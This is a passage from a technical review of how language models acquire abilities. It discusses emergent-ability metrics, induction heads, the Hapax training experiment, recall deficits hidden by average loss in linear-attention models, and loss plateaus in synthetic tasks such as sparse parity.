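Even so, scoring can't explain the whole delay in Lv's runs. Under the same assumption, a score of 5% means that p is 0.61, and a score of 50% means that p is 0.89. Accuracy surged between 10 and 15 billion tokens, so the model must still have been getting noticeably better at predicting individual tokens then. Lv and colleagues give only exact-match results for random strings, so we don't know how gradual that improvement was.

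### The argument that sharp jumps come from the metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) applies this arithmetic more generally to reports of emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. It proposes that the probability of each correct token improves smoothly with model size, and that researchers create the jump by choosing a metric that distorts the improvement. Exact match raises the probability to the power of the answer's length. A multiple-choice score changes only when the right option overtakes the others.

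"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested how the scoring method affects arithmetic results for GPT-3 models of several sizes. Scored by exact match, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits appeared suddenly as model size increased. When the same outputs were scored by the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer correct, performance improved smoothly. A larger test set also showed that even the smallest models were right more often than chance, which a small test had been too coarse to detect.

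A wider check used BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. More than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent on these tasks appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the arithmetic experiment, because an ability that really did arrive suddenly would also look sudden under those metrics.

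Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. The same mathematics applies to checkpoints of one model, with training time in place of size. Their starting assumption, that the loss falls smoothly, needs checking in each case, however, and several researchers have found jumps that survive a change of metric:

- *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which had considered the problem earlier, rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit and found the same sudden improvement. Partial credit does not guarantee a smooth metric, though: Schaeffer and colleagues count one such score, ROUGE-L-Sum, among those that can create a jump.
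- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic that stay discontinuous. It also criticizes the cut-off used in the BIG-Bench analysis. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, too low to count, despite the obvious leap at the end.
- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and a squared-error score all began to improve at the same level of pre-training loss.
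- Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add long numbers and scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous counterpart of exact match. The runs still fell into two separate groups, one successful and one not.

Olsson and colleagues found a bump in the average loss, which Schaeffer and colleagues assume to be smooth. No scoring threshold could have produced the bump, so for copying it is the best reply to the argument that abilities only seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored.

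The sudden rise in the prefix-matching score is less conclusive than it looks, even though the score is continuous. A head converts its raw preference for each position into a share of attention through an exponential function. Suppose there are 100 positions, and the raw preference is 0 for all but the correct one. If the raw preference for the correct position rises steadily from 2 to 4.6 to 7, its share of attention goes from 7% to 50% to 92%. Some of the abruptness in such plots could therefore come from this conversion.

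Differences in scoring therefore explain why copying appears at different points in training on different tests, and latest under exact match. They don't account for the early, abrupt change in the circuit.

### Training a model without a reward for copying

The early bump led Olsson and colleagues to suggest that induction heads might be responsible for most of what large models learn from their input, including tasks well beyond repetition. If so, many other abilities would appear when copying circuits form. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by removing the training signal for copying.

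They trained a model with a billion weights on 41.7 billion tokens, using the same text and settings as Pythia. Whenever a token completed a pair that had already occurred in the same input, they left it out of the loss. The model still read the token, but its prediction of that token did not affect the weights. The method, which they call Hapax after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text, removed 31.7% of all tokens from the loss. The share is so large partly because this corpus, the Pile, is unusually repetitive. Multiplying the average frequency and reliability that Aoyama and colleagues measured gives a share of about 36% for 1,024-token stretches of the Pile, but only 6% for the web text in their own experiments.

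The intervention suppressed copying. After 5,000 updates, a normally trained model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the Hapax model. A control model that skipped the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so losing training signal did not by itself cause the drop. By the end of training, only one of the Hapax model's 128 heads had ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the normal model. The Hapax model's scores also rose gradually instead of all at once.

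Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks that require more than copying. For example, after a few examples such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing", the model has to complete "Egypt" with "Cairo". The Hapax model averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. When the researchers excluded the correct answer from the examples, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%, and both began to improve at about the same point in training. Abilities of this kind can evidently develop without a prior burst of induction heads.

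The Hapax model's lead should be interpreted cautiously, because Hapax does more than remove the reward for copying. Suppose "Zor vik" has occurred once and the model reads "Zor" again. The position counts toward the loss only if something other than "vik" follows. The best policy under this rule is to give "vik" no probability, so the model learns to avoid repetition, which helps when no example contains the right answer. On three sentence-level tasks, where the same few labels recur, the Hapax model scored 9.4% against 39.2% for the comparison model in the ordinary version, and 18.1% against 4.7% in the version that excludes the answer from the examples. Translation and grammar tasks are a fairer comparison, since their results hardly depend on the version. The Hapax model was ahead on both groups, though translation scores stayed below 7%.

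To avoid a repetition, a model also has to find the earlier "Zor" and see what came next. This may be why some of the circuit survived. Of the ten Hapax heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the repeated token, compared with two in the normal model. The experiment shows that models can learn these tasks without becoming good at copying, but not that they can learn them without looking back for matching tokens.

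The same side effect adds to the Hapax model's loss. After 5,000 updates, the average loss on held-out text was 2.67 nats for the normal model, 2.70 for the control and 3.76 for the Hapax model. A model that only lacked induction heads would have a loss below 3.76, because it would still predict common pairs such as "of the" from general knowledge of English, while the Hapax model had learned to predict something new.

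The main comparison uses only one run of each kind, although two more pairs of runs on different hardware and a pair using models with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results. Feucht and colleagues had already found that translating single words depends on the heads that copy whole words, and such heads also formed under Hapax.

Şahin and colleagues also compared the two models on the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Over all text, the normal model showed the sudden jump, while the Hapax model got worse. When they kept only passages in which neither token could be predicted by copying, the normal model's jump disappeared and the two models became statistically indistinguishable. The sudden gain that Olsson and colleagues measured therefore came mainly from copying, and models can learn to use their input in other ways without a comparable jump in the loss.

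## How little a missing copying ability adds to the average loss

Learning to copy left a visible bump in the loss curves that Olsson and colleagues recorded. Even so, one model can be much worse at copying than another without having a higher average loss. The reason is arithmetic. If every token in a text belongs to one of n types, the average loss is

L = s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + … + sₙLₙ

where sᵢ is the share of tokens that belong to type i and Lᵢ is the average loss on those tokens alone. The difference between two models is the same sum, with the difference on each type in place of the loss.

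Suppose two models differ only on one type of token, which makes up 2% of the text, and the first model gives those tokens half the probability that the second does. The first model's loss on those tokens is 0.69 nats higher, but its average loss over all tokens is only 0.014 nats higher. It could make up that difference by raising its probabilities on all the other tokens by 1.4%.

To measure copying in ordinary text, researchers look at tokens that complete a pair of adjacent tokens that has already occurred in the same input but is rare in the corpus. In a story about Mr Zorvik, whose name is split into "Zor" and "vik", the second "vik" counts, but the "the" in a repeated "of the" does not, because that pair is common.

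### Where attention had its advantage

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) used this category to compare transformers with gated convolutions, a family of models without attention. A gated convolution combines each token with earlier ones through filters that stay the same for every input, so what it takes from an earlier token depends largely on how far back that token is. This takes little compute on long inputs, but it works poorly for finding an earlier "Zor" that could be anywhere.

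The researchers trained both kinds of model on 10 billion tokens of the Pile. A transformer with 125 million weights reached an average loss of 2.40 nats, and Hyena, a gated convolution with 158 million weights, reached 2.45. Rare repeated pairs made up 6.4% of the tokens. On those, the transformer's loss was 0.77 nats and Hyena's was 1.61. Multiplying the difference of 0.84 nats by 0.064 gives 0.054 nats, which accounts for the whole gap between the averages. On all other tokens, Hyena was slightly better.

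Across the gated convolutions in the study, rare repeated pairs explained 82% of the average gap. A Hyena model had a higher loss on these tokens (1.23 nats) than a transformer with 70 million weights (0.88 nats), even though the Hyena model was 20 times as large.

Hyena matched the transformer on most text, but when the task was to recall a rare pair, it typically gave the right token less than half as much probability as the transformer did. Someone who saw only the averages of 2.40 and 2.45 might have concluded that Hyena was a little worse at everything.

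### A lower average loss with worse recall

In November 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated this analysis with newer models in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. They found one with better average loss than a transformer but worse recall.

Standard attention, which the paper calls softmax attention, keeps a record of every earlier token and compares the current token with all of them. Linear attention keeps a table of numbers of fixed size, the state. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v and adds their product to the state S. To look something up, it multiplies the state by a query q, which returns mostly the values whose keys resemble q:

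Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ  and  oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

The computation per token stays the same however long the input gets, but the stored items overlap and interfere with one another. Newer designs limit this interference with a forget gate, which fades old items, or with the delta rule, which corrects what the state already holds for a key. Kimi Delta Attention uses both.

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a softmax model and four linear models, each with about 340 million weights, on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages. They measured the loss on 16 million held-out tokens, of which 273,070 (1.7%) completed rare repeated pairs. The softmax model's loss was 2.39 nats on ordinary tokens and 0.89 on rare repeated pairs. The table shows how many nats each linear model's loss was above or below the softmax model's. The last two columns are calculated from the published losses and counts.

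| Model | Ordinary tokens | Rare repeated pairs | What the rare pairs add to the average | Difference in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | +0.04 | +0.18 | +0.003 | +0.042 |
| Gated Linear Attention | +0.02 | +0.22 | +0.004 | +0.023 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +0.01 | +0.14 | +0.002 | +0.012 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.002 | −0.018 |

All four models are worse at recall, but this adds less than 0.004 nats to each model's average loss. The published figures for ordinary tokens are rounded to two decimals, which could shift the last column by up to 0.005 nats, more than the effect of the worse recall.

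Kimi Delta Attention's loss is 0.02 nats lower than the softmax model's on 98.3% of the tokens and 0.12 nats higher on the rest, so its average loss is lower. An engineer who chose between them by average loss would pick the model with worse recall, and would notice the difference in use. On FDA, which tests whether a model can extract specified details from long documents, the softmax model answered 50.5% of questions correctly and Kimi Delta Attention answered 12.6%.

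The deficit grows with distance. When the pair last occurred at least 512 tokens earlier, the linear models' loss was 0.33 to 0.56 nats higher than the softmax model's, but only 0.3% of all tokens meet this condition. The researchers also measured the gap on the second mention of rare single tokens. When the first mention was at least 512 tokens back and the same token preceded both mentions, the gap reached 0.85 nats for Gated Linear Attention. That model then typically gives the right token less than half the probability that the softmax model does, yet these cases add less than 0.0002 nats to the average. The gap was at most 0.20 nats when the preceding tokens differed, so the linear models are weakest at the lookup that induction heads perform.

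This weakness can also go unnoticed with ordinary questions. In one check, the researchers replaced the answer in each document with a random phrase, so that a model could only get the phrase from the input. When asked the original question from TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, the softmax model produced the phrase 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. When prompted instead with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, they produced it 73.8% and 60.3% of the time, respectively.

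### How much of the text depends on recall

A missing copying ability adds more to the average loss in some corpora than in others. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that the share of rare repeated pairs rises from 1.7% to 2.4% on the same web text when they use GPT-2's tokenizer, as the *Zoology* study did. In a version of the Pile without most of its books and subtitles, the share is 4.3%. They suggest that the missing books and subtitles may explain much of the remaining gap to 6.4%.

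DeltaNet's recall deficit raised its average loss by 0.003 nats, about 17 times less than the 0.054 nats Hyena's deficit added. The share of tokens involved is nearly four times smaller, and the deficit on each one is nearly five times smaller. Newer linear models recall much better than gated convolutions did, so the remaining deficit is harder to see in the average.

A model with no recall at all would be easier to spot. If it predicted rare repeated pairs as badly as the softmax model predicts rare tokens on their first mention, where the loss is 5.79 nats, its average loss would be 4.9 × 0.017, or about 0.08 nats, higher. A careful comparison of two finished models would reveal that difference, but a fall of that size spread over billions of tokens would be almost invisible on a training curve.

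This fits with the early bump in the loss. When a model first learns to copy, its loss can drop visibly because it can improve on common repeated pairs as well as rare ones, and repeated pairs of all kinds account for 23% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu and 41% in the reduced Pile. Accurate recall of rare items from far back, which is closer to what Lv and colleagues tested, helps with a tiny fraction of tokens, so a model can acquire it with hardly any drop in loss.

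### Too little memory, or too little reason to use it

A model with a fixed-size state might recall badly because the state is too small. Or the state might be large enough, but the model gets too little signal from training to learn to use it.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that no model can reliably reproduce a random sequence from a state that holds fewer bits than the sequence contains. A random sequence of L tokens from a vocabulary of D contains L × log₂D bits. The limit on length is often high. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has room for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and modern states are much larger. Jelassi and colleagues remark that a model whose state could hold the text may still not learn to store it there.

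Their experiments suggested that learning was harder for such models. When they trained models with about 160 million weights to copy strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, a widely used design with a fixed-size state. Published Mamba models also did worse than Pythia transformers of similar size at looking up a number in a phone book placed in the input, although Mamba had the lower loss on the Pile.

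Lindqvist and Orvieto measured the capacity directly. Each layer of their linear language models has a state of 131,072 numbers. They trained a single layer with a state of this size to memorize 4,096 random pairs of tokens from an input of about 16,000 tokens and return the second token of each pair when given the first. DeltaNet returned 3,442 correctly. An average input of 4,096 tokens from FineWeb-Edu contains only about 70 rare repeated pairs, and the language models have 20 layers. (The comparison flatters the models somewhat, because a model reading ordinary text can't know which pairs will come up again and has to store many that never do.)

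They then tested whether ordinary pre-training had taught the full models to copy. They gave each model the same passage twice in a row and counted how many tokens of the second copy it predicted correctly. At each step the model received the correct preceding tokens, so an error didn't affect later predictions. With a passage of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model got 95.4% right and DeltaNet 56%. DeltaNet can predict about half the tokens of a passage it hasn't seen before, so it gained little from the first copy.

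After fine-tuning on this task, DeltaNet copied passages of 4,096 tokens with 99.8% accuracy. Its state was the same size as before, so lack of memory can't have caused the earlier failure. But the fine-tuning also made DeltaNet much worse at modelling language. Its accuracy on passages it had not seen before fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

Two experiments that changed only the prompt also suggest that memory isn't the only limit. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) gave Mamba-type models a phone book to search and told them in advance which person to look for. It reports that putting the word "target" before the right entry improved accuracy substantially. The state was no larger, but the model could more easily identify which entry to keep.

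Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, got a similar effect by giving models the whole prompt twice, so that they had already processed the question before the second reading. Repeating the prompt raised the average score of a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights on six recall tests from 42.8% to 52.6%. Without the repetition, it trailed a transformer with 1.3 billion weights by five points, even though the two had equal perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss). Repetition also helped the transformer, which stayed about five points ahead.

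### Two changes to training and what they cost

Fine-tuning showed that DeltaNet could copy, but not that a linear model could recall well and still be a good language model. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore made two changes over the last 20% of pre-training to strengthen the incentive for recall.

The first method was to copy passages averaging 64 tokens to later places in the same input until copied text made up roughly 10% of the tokens. This raised the share of rare repeated pairs from 1.7% to 2.9%.

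The second was to give more weight to tokens that benefit from distant text. For each token, they compared the probability the model gave it with the full input and with a window of at most 512 tokens. If the full input raised the probability by a factor of more than e (about 2.7), the token counted that many times in the loss, up to a maximum of five. Otherwise it counted once. The rule also skipped tokens near the start of a window, where the short version had too little text for a fair comparison. Suppose a name has a probability of 0.30 with the full input and 0.10 with the short window. The factor is 3, so the name counts three times. If the probabilities were 0.30 and 0.15, the factor would be 2 and the name would count once. The rule can only strengthen an ability the model already has to some degree, because a distant cue that the model doesn't yet use affects neither probability.

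The results for Kimi Delta Attention were:

| Training | Change in average loss (nats) | Document extraction | Accuracy with a four-word cue | Loss on distant rare pairs, relative to the standard softmax model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 21.0% | 43.6% | +0.33 |
| Repeated sentences | +0.012 | 31.1% | 58.7% | +0.23 |
| Reweighted loss | +0.033 | 29.5% | 51.7% | −0.10 |
| Both | +0.054 | 39.1% | 66.1% | −0.15 |

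Making both changes improved the model's recall but raised its average loss. Its score on document extraction nearly doubled, and it overtook the standard softmax model on rare pairs from at least 512 tokens back. The loss rose by 0.054 nats, three times the model's earlier lead over the softmax model. A researcher who looked only at the loss would have judged both changes to be mistakes.

The decomposition shows that better predictions on rare repeated pairs, near and far together, lower the average loss by only about 0.0015 nats. With these two methods, worse predictions on other tokens raised the average by more than 30 times as much. Ordinary training minimizes the average, so it doesn't find this solution by itself. Similarly, in the middle of a transformer's training, better recall of distant details competes with every other improvement that would lower the loss.

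All these runs used the same state size, number of tokens and number of updates. Changing the incentive closed the gap on distant pairs for all four linear models, which it could not have done if the state had been too small. This is strong evidence that ordinary training left capacity unused. But a weak incentive can't be the whole explanation, because the softmax model trained on the same text and did learn to copy. Recall seems to be easier to learn for a model that keeps every token than for one that has to learn what to store. The softmax model also had unused ability, since both changes together cut its loss on distant rare pairs by 0.37 nats, and it remained ahead of every linear model trained in the same way.

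Lindqvist and Orvieto also tried the more direct approach of counting every rare repeated pair five times. This raised document extraction by 2.6 points, far less than either of the other methods. Rare repeated pairs are a convenient sign of recall, but they don't cover everything a model needs to find information in a document.

Better recall of single tokens didn't always lead to correct answers either. In one test, the model had to find a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of ordinary text. With both changes, Gated DeltaNet's score under one wording of the prompt fell from 72% to 4%, even though it still predicted 88% of the answer's tokens correctly when given the tokens before them. Each setting had only one run, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance. The large gains are more trustworthy because they appeared in all four linear designs.

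Applying both changes from the start of training worked better. Kimi Delta Attention then reached 48.9% on document extraction, close to the standard softmax model's 52.1%, and perplexity rose by about as much as when the changes came only at the end.

Further ordinary training may not help. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), which studies an alternative to softmax attention, reports that training a model with 77 million weights on five times as many tokens lowered its loss but worsened its recall of repeated rare pairs at every distance.

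### Larger models and standard benchmarks

The models in these experiments are small, and a weakness at 340 million weights might disappear at several billion. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) tested this with models of 8 billion weights, trained on the same text with the same settings. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 averaged 64.2% on a set of standard benchmarks and the transformer averaged 62.4%. But the Mamba models still had difficulty looking up entries in a phone book, however long they trained.

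Some weaknesses shrank with more training. With five worked examples in the prompt, Mamba-2 trailed the Transformer on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by 17 points after 1.1 trillion training tokens and by 1.4 points after 3.5 trillion. Waleffe and colleagues also built a hybrid in which only 4 of 56 layers used attention. A version of it trained for long inputs found the right entry every time, even in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens.

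In the largest comparison, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on one to two trillion tokens each. Three families of linear model matched or beat transformers on the average of 13 standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu then gave every model a much simpler task. The input states the birth years of five people in sentences such as "Ann was born in the year of 1987", separated by unrelated Wikipedia text. The model has to give the first person's birth year.

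Without the extra text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, the transformers stayed at 99.5% or above, while the linear models ranged from 72% to 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear model with 8 billion weights scored 68%, and both transformers of that size scored above 97%. All these inputs were well within the length used in training.

Five names and years take up very little room in a state with hundreds of thousands of numbers per layer, so Allen-Zhu considers a shortage of memory unlikely. Because the question comes last, a linear model has to learn to keep the birth years in its state while it processes hundreds of other tokens, whereas a transformer still has every token available when it reaches the question. The linear models improved at this as their size increased from 1.3 to 8 billion weights, but they learned it far more slowly than transformers.

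This result is mainly about benchmark averages and is weaker evidence about loss. The benchmarks can miss poor recall from the input because they largely test knowledge stored in a model's weights, which linear models are good at. The average loss misses it for a different reason. Allen-Zhu makes one comparison that involves loss. At 8 billion weights, every linear model had a lower perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, than the plain transformer (9.20 to 9.47, against 9.60), but was worse at recalling birth years. A second transformer, with added connections between neighbouring tokens, had the lowest perplexity of all, 9.19, and excellent recall. Ranking the models by perplexity would therefore put the best model for this task first but the plain transformer too low.

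## Theory and synthetic tasks on why an ability is learned late

Accurate recall reduces a model's loss on ordinary text only a little, which is one reason the ability can come late. But delays also occur in synthetic tasks where a single ability accounts for nearly all of the loss. Transformers trained on these tasks make almost no visible progress for a long time, then improve quickly. In the simplest of these tasks, researchers can calculate the delay.

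### One relevant token among many

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) gave a model T tokens, each a random list of d numbers. The correct output is a fixed linear function of only the last token. The model has to learn both which token to attend to and which function to apply to it. It starts with output weights of zero and uniform attention, so each token gets 1/T of the attention.

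Two numbers then describe the whole course of training. The first, w, measures how far the output weights have moved towards the correct ones, from 0 at the start to √d at the end. The second, Δa, is the model's raw preference for the relevant token over any other. It determines the relevant token's share of attention:

α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa))

If the updates are very small, the two numbers change over training time t as follows:

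dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w / (d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) × [w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w² / (d(T − 1))]

In each equation, the first term comes from the relevant token and the second from the noise of the others. Learning goes through three stages:

1. At the start w is 0, so the whole right-hand side of the second equation is 0. The output is zero whichever token the model reads, and attention gets no training signal.
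2. The output weights do get a signal, but a faint one, because the relevant token makes up only 1/T of what reaches them. They grow at a rate of 1/(√d·T).
3. Once w is above zero, reading more of the relevant token improves the output, so attention shifts towards it. The output weights then get a clearer signal, and each process speeds up the other.

Close to the start, the equations simplify. With λ = 1/(√d·T), they become dw/dt = λ(1 + Δa) and dΔa/dt = λw, and the solution is w = sinh(λt) and Δa = cosh(λt) − 1. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε is then roughly

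t = (√d·T/2) × ln(2ε√d·T)

The square root covers only d, so a longer input delays learning more than a larger d does. (The main text of the paper leaves out the 2 inside the logarithm, but the derivation in its appendix includes it. The difference is small.)

For an input of 4,096 tokens with d = 64, √d·T equals 32,768. After 16,384 units of training time, w has reached 0.52, compared with an eventual value of 8, and attention to the relevant token has risen by about 14%. The loss has fallen by less than 0.01%, which would be too small to see on a plot.

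Zucchet and colleagues also simulated the full equations and fitted a law to the length of the plateau, which they measured as the time until the loss had fallen by 80%:

plateau = 1.51 × T^0.99 × B^(−0.99) × d^0.49

B is the number of times the relevant token appears in the input. For the example above, the law gives a plateau of about 43,700 units of time when B = 1 and about 11,100 when B = 4. The second plateau is roughly a quarter as long because uniform attention gives the relevant content four times as large a share.

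The simplified formula is about right on how the plateau's length depends on T and d, but for the same example it gives a length of 178,000, which is four times too long. The formula treats attention as growing in proportion to Δa, when it grows exponentially with Δa. Keeping the exponential in the early equations leads to runaway growth after about 1.25 × √d·T, or 41,000 units, which is close to the simulations.

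### The same task in a real transformer

When the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on a harder version of the task, with the relevant token marked by a flag and placed at random, the sudden transition remained, but the plateau now grew as d^1.29 × T^0.80 × B^(−0.80). Four appearances therefore cut it to a third instead of a quarter. In further tests, keeping the relevant token in a fixed position lowered the exponent of T to about 0.3. Replacing Adam, the usual method of calculating updates, with plain gradient descent made learning up to nearly a hundred times slower. The mechanism seems to carry over to transformers, but the numbers depend on the details of the task and the training method, and nobody could use a large model's context length in such a law to predict when an ability will appear.

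Zucchet and colleagues then turned to associative recall. The input lists pairs of tokens and ends with the first token of one pair, and the model has to supply the second. A four-layer transformer learned this in one abrupt transition after

plateau = 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

updates. Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait almost five times as long. The circuit needs two selective attention steps, and the model learned them at the same time. The researchers suspect that this is why the number of pairs matters so much, since each step is of little use until the other works, but they haven't tested the idea.

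In natural text, a longer context usually has the opposite effect. According to the formula Aoyama and colleagues fitted, doubling the context size cuts the number of updates before induction heads form by about a third. The two results are compatible because each synthetic sequence contains one question however long it is, while a longer stretch of real text contains more repeated pairs, each of which gives the model another chance to learn.

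It is also unclear how many sudden abilities this mechanism explains, since networks without attention can learn abruptly too. Most reports of emergent abilities in large models plot performance against the total computation used in training, which combines model size and training time. Zucchet and colleagues point out that such plots can't show whether an ability required more training or a larger model.

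### What a model does during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked at the outputs and internal states of small transformers while their loss was flat. In their main task, the input is 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. The first output repeats the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring numbers modulo 17. For an input that starts 5, 14, 9, the output should start 5, 2, 6.

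The model soon got the first output right, because that only required copying. It did poorly on the rest and often repeated itself. After about 50 updates, around 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. Its internal states at different output positions had also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Within the model, the states were this similar only after the attention layer, which makes sense because every position takes in much the same mixture of information until attention becomes selective.

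The share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run. It was already rising between updates 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved.

Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention was slowing the model's learning by changing it directly. When they multiplied attention to the correct positions by ten from the start, the model learned faster and its internal states never became as similar to each other. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. When they froze the attention and embedding weights from a finished model and trained the remaining layers from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Doing the same with the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, made little difference. For this task, learning where to attend takes most of the time. Their paper leaves open why this is so slow.

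Some tasks, such as copying a whole sequence, hardly have a plateau, perhaps because each token's source is always the same distance back and the model can find it by position alone. In the copying task that Lv and colleagues tested, the model has to find the right place by its content.

Gopalani and Hu also found near-parallel states in real language models, but only very early in training. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity between states rose above 0.9 within a few updates. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, the average similarity was 0.93 at update 150 and had dropped to 0.43 by update 600. The surge in Lv's runs came after about 28,600 updates, so this early phase can't have delayed it.

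### A plateau that looks like the floor

A similar delay occurs when a model learns facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million weights on short biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. To check that the model had learned facts and not just sentences, they tested it on reworded biographies of the same people and measured the loss only on the tokens that give the attributes.

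The model first learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Its loss then stayed flat at the lowest value possible using only these overall frequencies, with no information about individuals. It began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau, which lasted until about 0.43 × N^0.81 updates for N people, or roughly 750 updates for 10,000 people and 4,800 for 100,000.

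This kind of plateau is especially misleading because the loss settles at the entropy of the attributes. Someone who didn't know that the same people kept reappearing might reasonably conclude that the model had reached the lowest possible loss.

The researchers showed that useful attention patterns form during the plateau. They saved a model's attention patterns at several points in training, then trained new models from scratch using those patterns instead of their own. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new models learn faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau altogether. But patterns from the first 500 to 1,000 updates were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the model attended to the words that indicate the type of attribute and attended less to the person's name, which helped it learn overall frequencies, the easy part, but slowed its learning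 of the harder part.

Attention may be only part of the explanation, because the plateau also appeared in recurrent models, which read text without attention. A second explanation, which could also be true, is that any model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person, and this takes longer when there are more people. Zucchet and colleagues see the plateau's nearly proportional growth with the number of people as support for this explanation.

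### Sparse parity, where a partial solution earns nothing

Being partly right improves a model's performance slightly in the tasks so far, but not in sparse parity. The input is a string of n random bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. The model isn't told which bits matter.

Suppose the answer is whether bits 2, 7 and 9 of a 50-bit string contain an odd number of 1s. A model that has identified bits 2 and 7 but not bit 9 can only guess, since bit 9 reverses the answer half the time. Its loss is 0.69 nats, the same as if it had identified none of them. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50, and a wrong choice doesn't show which of its bits are correct.

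Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of small network, including transformers, on this problem. Most made no apparent progress for a long time, and then their error fell rapidly. The number of updates needed grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, so each additional relevant bit multiplied the training required.

Barak and colleagues found that the training signal is very slightly different for the relevant bits from the beginning, so the right weights grow steadily while the error stays near 50%. For an idealized network, they proved that the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all of the training before success. The timing of success also suggests that the networks were not searching at random. A random search sometimes succeeds on one of its first tries, but in a million trials no network finished much earlier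 than usual. Networks that started from the same weights finished at similar times even when they saw different examples.

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) also reports that useful internal features develop gradually before a sudden improvement on the whole task. The models saw each example only once, and both training and test performance were poor at first. In grokking, the model memorizes its training data first, but this hidden progress doesn't require that. This makes it a better candidate than grokking for explaining delays in pre-training.

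Copying in ordinary text is easier to learn than parity because parts of the solution are useful on their own. Knowing the preceding token helps a model predict common word pairs, and simply favouring tokens already in the input helps somewhat in predicting repeated names. Parity has no such useful parts, so a model can train for a long time before learning it.

### Many sudden steps and one smooth curve

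In a synthetic task, the whole loss depends on one ability or a few, so the loss curve looks like a staircase when each ability arrives suddenly after a long plateau. In a language model's pre-training, many such steps may add up to a smooth curve, as the blog post on grokking suggested.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that what a model learns comes in separate units, which they call quanta. Each is a fact or skill that the model either has or lacks. They also assume that models learn the most frequently needed quanta first, and that the share of predictions needing the k-th one follows a power law:

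pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the predictions that need it. A model that has learned the first n quanta still has the higher loss on predictions that need any of the others. Adding up their shares gives

L = a + C(b − a) × n^(−α)

where C is a constant. If a quantum that is half as common takes twice as many updates to learn, then after S updates the reducible part of the loss is proportional to S^(−α/(α+1)). This is a smooth curve with a long tail, even though every step in it is sudden.

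To show that this can happen in a real network, the researchers combined 500 parity problems into one task. Each problem depended on its own three of the same 100 bits, and a marker in the input showed which problem to solve. They set α to 0.4, which made the first problem by far the most common. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times and the overall loss fell smoothly.

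With these settings, the hundredth problem makes up about 0.05% of the examples. When the network learns it, the loss on that problem falls from 0.69 nats to nearly zero, but the average loss falls by only 0.0004 nats. The network can therefore learn many quanta while the loss curve is almost flat. According to the formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 11 times as many updates, and the number of learned quanta grows more than fivefold in that time.

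The theory is also consistent with the bump that Olsson and colleagues saw, since a skill that many predictions need produces a visible step.

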